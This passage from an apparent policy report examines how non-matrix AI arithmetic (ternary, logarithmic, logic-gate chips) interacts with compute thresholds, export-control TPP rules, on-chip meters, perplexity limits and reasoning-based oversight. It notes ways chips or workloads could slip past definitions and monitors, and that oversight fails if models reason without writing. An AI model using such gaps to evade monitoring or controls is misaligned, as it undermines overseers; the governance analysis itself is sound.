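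These gaps probably matter less than they seem to. The threshold in the AI Act only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users. It can change the threshold too, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for doing so automatically. Designing a chip to escape the definition would take a company years, and the Commission could close the gap in less time.

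A real gain in efficiency is harder to deal with, and its effect depends on what gets cheaper. If each operation costs less but a model still needs as many of them, 10²⁵ operations produce a model about as capable as before, and no more dangerous. The threshold still applies to the same models, but more companies can afford to reach it. At the H100 prices used earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $17.5 million, and a tenfold saving would reduce that to $1.75 million. Heim and Koessler mention cheaper computing as a possible reason to raise a threshold, because the rules would start to burden smaller developers.

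A better algorithm has the opposite effect. If it gives the same performance with a tenth of the operations, a model that used to require 10²⁶ operations now requires 10²⁵ and falls below a threshold set at the old level. Heim and Koessler accept this as a reason to lower thresholds over time, but think the shift may well be gradual. Ternary weights and logarithmic arithmetic mostly reduce the hardware and energy each operation needs, so they shouldn't cause this problem. A primitive with a steeper scaling curve would cause it. If Byrnes is right about a sudden jump, regulators might have no time to lower the threshold.

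### How export controls measure a chip

US export controls depend on the primitive more directly, because they measure what a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the current measure, total processing performance or TPP:

```
TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units
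```

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, and the bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. An H100 does 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. Controls on data-centre chips begin at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if the chip's performance per square millimetre is high enough.

TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by their bit length, so a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. But NVIDIA has trained models in 4 bits with almost no loss of quality, so a chip with a given TPP can now do nearly twice as much useful training as it could in 8 bits. Regulators would have to lower the limits as number formats shrink to keep the controls equally strict.

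The formula should cover a logarithmic chip, because the definition concerns the result, D = A × B + C, not the circuit, and adding two logarithms multiplies the numbers they represent. A Napier chip would have a TPP of about 16,900 based on Tensordyne's figures, slightly more than an H100. A ternary chip also computes A × B + C, with B limited to three values, and its 8-bit activations would set the bit length. Its manufacturer could argue that the chip never multiplies, but I think this would probably fail.

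Lookup tables fit the TPP formula less well, because one reading from a MADDNESS table replaces a whole group of multiplications, and it's unclear whether to count all of them or none. A circuit built only for logic-gate networks does no multiply-accumulates, so its TPP would be zero. The list of covered chips includes FPGAs by name, but the formula rates them by how fast they could do multiply-accumulates, which is a poor guide to how fast they run a gate network.

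Analogue chips seem to be outside this entry, because it covers only chips with "digital processing units". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) had explicitly covered analogue units, along with photonic units, memristors and "spiking" units that imitate nerve cells. It also counted operations on single bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed those paragraphs after companies complained that the calculation could be done in several ways. Some photonic machines may still need a licence, since a separate entry covers optical computers and their specially designed components.

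The older text shows why it's hard to write a rule for every primitive. It said that a unit performs 2N - 1 operations each time it computes an output from N inputs, with each adjustable weight counting as another input. A neuron with four inputs and four weights would thus do 15 operations, compared with 8 by the usual convention. Read literally, the definition also covers a single logic gate, which has two inputs and so does three operations. Petersen and colleagues' largest network has 61 million gates. At 100 million updates per second, a chip running it would score about 18,300, nearly four times the limit of 4,800, for sorting small pictures into ten categories. (The 2022 rule also required a very fast connection to other chips, which might have exempted it.)

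The bureau kept TPP in its newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also withdrew the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced models. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had relaxed the policy for some chips bound for China, so that licence applications were decided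 case by case instead of being presumptively refused.

The 2025 text of the controls also covers high-bandwidth memory, which it measures in gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so this part of the controls hardly depends on arithmetic. Since memory often limits text generation more than arithmetic does, a country with efficient ternary or logarithmic chips would still need fast memory to run large models for many users.

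### Counting operations inside the chip

Limits built into hardware would be harder to update than a definition, which takes months to change, because chips last for years. Some proposals for an international agreement would build a meter into every AI chip to count its floating-point operations and stop it at a limit. Ansari reports that the H100 already has such counters, though engineers designed them for debugging, not for use against someone trying to cheat. One estimate in Ansari's survey gives 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. If developers switched to another primitive in that time, governments would have many meters that counted the wrong operations.

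Inspectors could also look for typical signs of AI work, such as the share of multiply-accumulates among a chip's instructions, but a ternary or gate-based chip wouldn't show that sign. Other signs depend less on the primitive, including power use, traffic between chips, and how many hours a customer rents them. According to Ansari, classifiers using such signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Inspectors can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity used, but they would need a new conversion factor for each kind of chip.

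### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, which also benefits the largest developers.

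Suppose one lab spends $1 billion on training and a smaller company spends $10 million. If a new primitive makes training ten times cheaper, the company can train a model that would have cost $100 million, and the lab can train one that would have cost $10 billion. The lab is still ahead by a factor of 100. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the biggest spenders, which gives governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

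A new primitive could shorten that time, depending on when it arrives. As a rough calculation, suppose the cost of a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year, a rate that combines Epoch AI's figure for growth in chip performance per dollar with its lowest estimate of software progress. If both budgets stay the same, the company needs a 100-fold fall in cost to reach the lab's level, which takes ln(100)/ln(4.5), or about 3.1 years. If both get a tenfold saving before the lab develops the dangerous capability, both reach it sooner and the gap stays at 3.1 years. If the saving comes just after the lab has developed it, the company needs only a further tenfold fall, and the gap shrinks to 1.5 years, which could halve the time available for building defences even though the lab gets the same saving.

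The leaders can also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them gains almost nothing. A lead is also of limited use if attacking is much easier than defending, which Pilz and colleagues think may be true in biotechnology.

Alternatives to matrix multiplication would also spread in different ways. The first customers for a new data-centre chip would mostly be companies that can order thousands, so the leading AI companies might pull further ahead for a few years. Models with ternary weights already run on ordinary laptops and phones, and anyone can download them.

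### Whether to restrict research on efficiency

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to hold back AI if they later decided they needed to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI. He considers an agreement that would ban training above a compute threshold and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. He lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement harder or impossible, and rates new paradigms and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If a dangerous model could be trained on a single home graphics card, monitoring data centres would achieve very little.

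Barnett calls dramatically more efficient paradigms speculative, and none of the alternatives to matrix multiplication comes close to making training that efficient. Their clearest effect is on who can run a finished model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run it. If someone released or stole a dangerous model, the authorities would have to find clusters that small. Ternary weights would let the model run on fewer chips and give a thief less data to copy. This makes enforcement harder today, even without a breakthrough in training.

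Barnett argues that governments would probably need some limits on AI research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Otherwise researchers would keep finding ways to train dangerous models below the threshold. Ideally, the limits would cover only work that increases general capabilities, and inspectors could interview researchers to check compliance. The paper leaves the exact scope open. For now, it recommends milder steps, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them.

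Such a line would be hard to draw through research on primitives, because the same result often serves both purposes. A better method for training ternary models could save a lab money on its next frontier model, and it could also give people an assistant that runs on their phone and doesn't send their data to a company. T-MAC already saves energy on ordinary computers, and networks of tables might suit medical implants. People use AI more when it's cheaper, so total electricity use may not fall, but the additional AI use is also worth something to them.

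Keeping AI expensive would also favour the few companies that can pay for it. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute, and recommend exempting small-scale computing. Cheap inference also helps safety work. For example, a company that uses one model to check another's output has to pay for both, and will check more of that output if checking costs less.

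Enforcement looks difficult as well. Barnett sees an advantage in how few researchers can advance the frontier, since inspectors could keep track of them. But research on new primitives also happens outside the frontier. Veldanda needed only a laptop, and Belcak and Wattenhofer needed only a single GPU.

The restriction might not delay AI by much either. By the earlier estimate, even a tenfold improvement in arithmetic would bring AI forward by only a few months. But that estimate is for a typical primitive, and Barnett worries about the rare exception. We can't reliably learn from small experiments whether a new design has a much steeper scaling curve, and once someone publishes the answer, it can't be made secret again.

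A cautious government could leave small experiments alone and require developers to report large tests of new designs. Confirming a steeper curve would take roughly 10²³ operations, far too many for a laptop. But a hundred H100s could do it in about a month, so the rule would also cover many ordinary projects. I think it is reasonable to monitor the largest tests, but the case for banning research on efficient arithmetic is weak on present evidence.

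### Capability tests and spending limits

Regulators could avoid the problem of counting operations by testing what a model can do. A test of whether it can find security holes gives the same kind of answer for a transformer and a network of logic gates. Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the models worth testing, then using tests to decide which safeguards each one needs. They wouldn't use tests as the first filter, because testing is harder than counting and can't start until the model exists. Barnett also worries that testing comes too late, because by the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer has made many copies, and nobody knows how to prove to other countries that all of them are gone.

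Spending is easy to measure in advance, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined an operation count with a cost of over $100 million. But a dollar limit works badly when operations get cheaper, a change that an operation count handles well. At the H100 prices used above, $100 million buys about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If a new primitive made operations ten times cheaper, the same money would buy 5.7 × 10²⁶. Limits on electricity use have the same weakness.

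### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of -log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is the loss that scaling laws predict. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the figures on a part of OpenAI's own code that its models hadn't trained on were as follows:

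| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, which are the usual choice. The models in the top and third rows are years of progress apart, even though the differences look small.

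Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed common limits on November 30. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would use perplexity alongside other evaluations and require developers to show adequate safeguards at each successive threshold. So far this is a proposal. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants the industry to adopt.

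Perplexity is a much better measure than an operation count when the primitive operation changes, because it doesn't depend on whether a model uses multiplications, additions or table lookups. It would show if a ternary model had a 5 percent higher loss than a transformer trained with the same number of operations, or if a gate network suddenly did better.

Two models with the same perplexity can have different strengths. Recurrent models such as Zhu and colleagues' are known to be weaker at looking up details from earlier in a text, and perplexity may hardly reflect this because it averages over all tokens. A regulator also can't measure perplexity before training. A developer can predict it from a scaling curve, but for a new primitive the curve would be the least certain part of the forecast.

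Pachocki's post also acknowledges that companies train and test on different data, so their perplexity figures aren't comparable, and that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Exame notes that improvements made after the initial training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

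A cheaper primitive would add to that pressure, because most of the alternatives cut the cost of inference, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference. A lab that had reached an agreed limit on perplexity could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and at a lower cost. Any agreement based on perplexity would therefore also need capability tests after all training has finished.

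### Whether a replacement would be easier to understand

People who worry about AI often complain that nobody understands what goes on inside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Barnett's institute, has described today's models as "giant inscrutable matrices". In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn argued in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* against the idea that replacing the matrices would make AI safer. On this view, much of the difficulty of understanding a network comes from the complexity of what it has learned, which any equally capable system would share. Matrices are at least simple and uniform, so the alternatives could easily be worse.

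The primitives in this report give some support to both sides. Ternary weights are easier to read one at a time. In the earlier worked example, the first output is the first input minus the second plus the fourth, apart from scaling. But a real layer adds and subtracts thousands of inputs for each output, and knowing the signs doesn't explain what the total means. Researchers mostly look for meaning in the activations, for example by searching for a pattern that appears whenever a text mentions a certain city. Ternary models have the usual kind of activations, so the same methods should work about as well on them, and logarithmic arithmetic changes even less.

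Each gate in a logic gate network has an exact and simple meaning, and chip designers already have software that can prove statements about circuits, such as that a certain output can never be 1. For a small controller in a medical device such as a pump, this could be an advantage over a neural network. But knowing what each gate does helps little in understanding a network of 61 million gates wired together at random. Such proofs also tend to get much harder as circuits grow, and someone has to state in logical terms what the network must never do, which is easy for a pump but very hard for a system that writes text.

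With a tree, researchers can see which 12 of the 4,095 neurons the network used for a given token, which narrows the search for an explanation. If a recurrent unit replaces attention, they lose the attention scores, which give some indication of which earlier words the model used. But all the information the model keeps about those words is in one state of fixed size, so researchers know where to look.

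Replacing matrix multiplication would have little effect on one current method of oversight, which is reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People and other models can read that text whatever arithmetic produced it. They would lose this method under a new paradigm that reasoned without writing anything down, even if it still used matrix multiplication.
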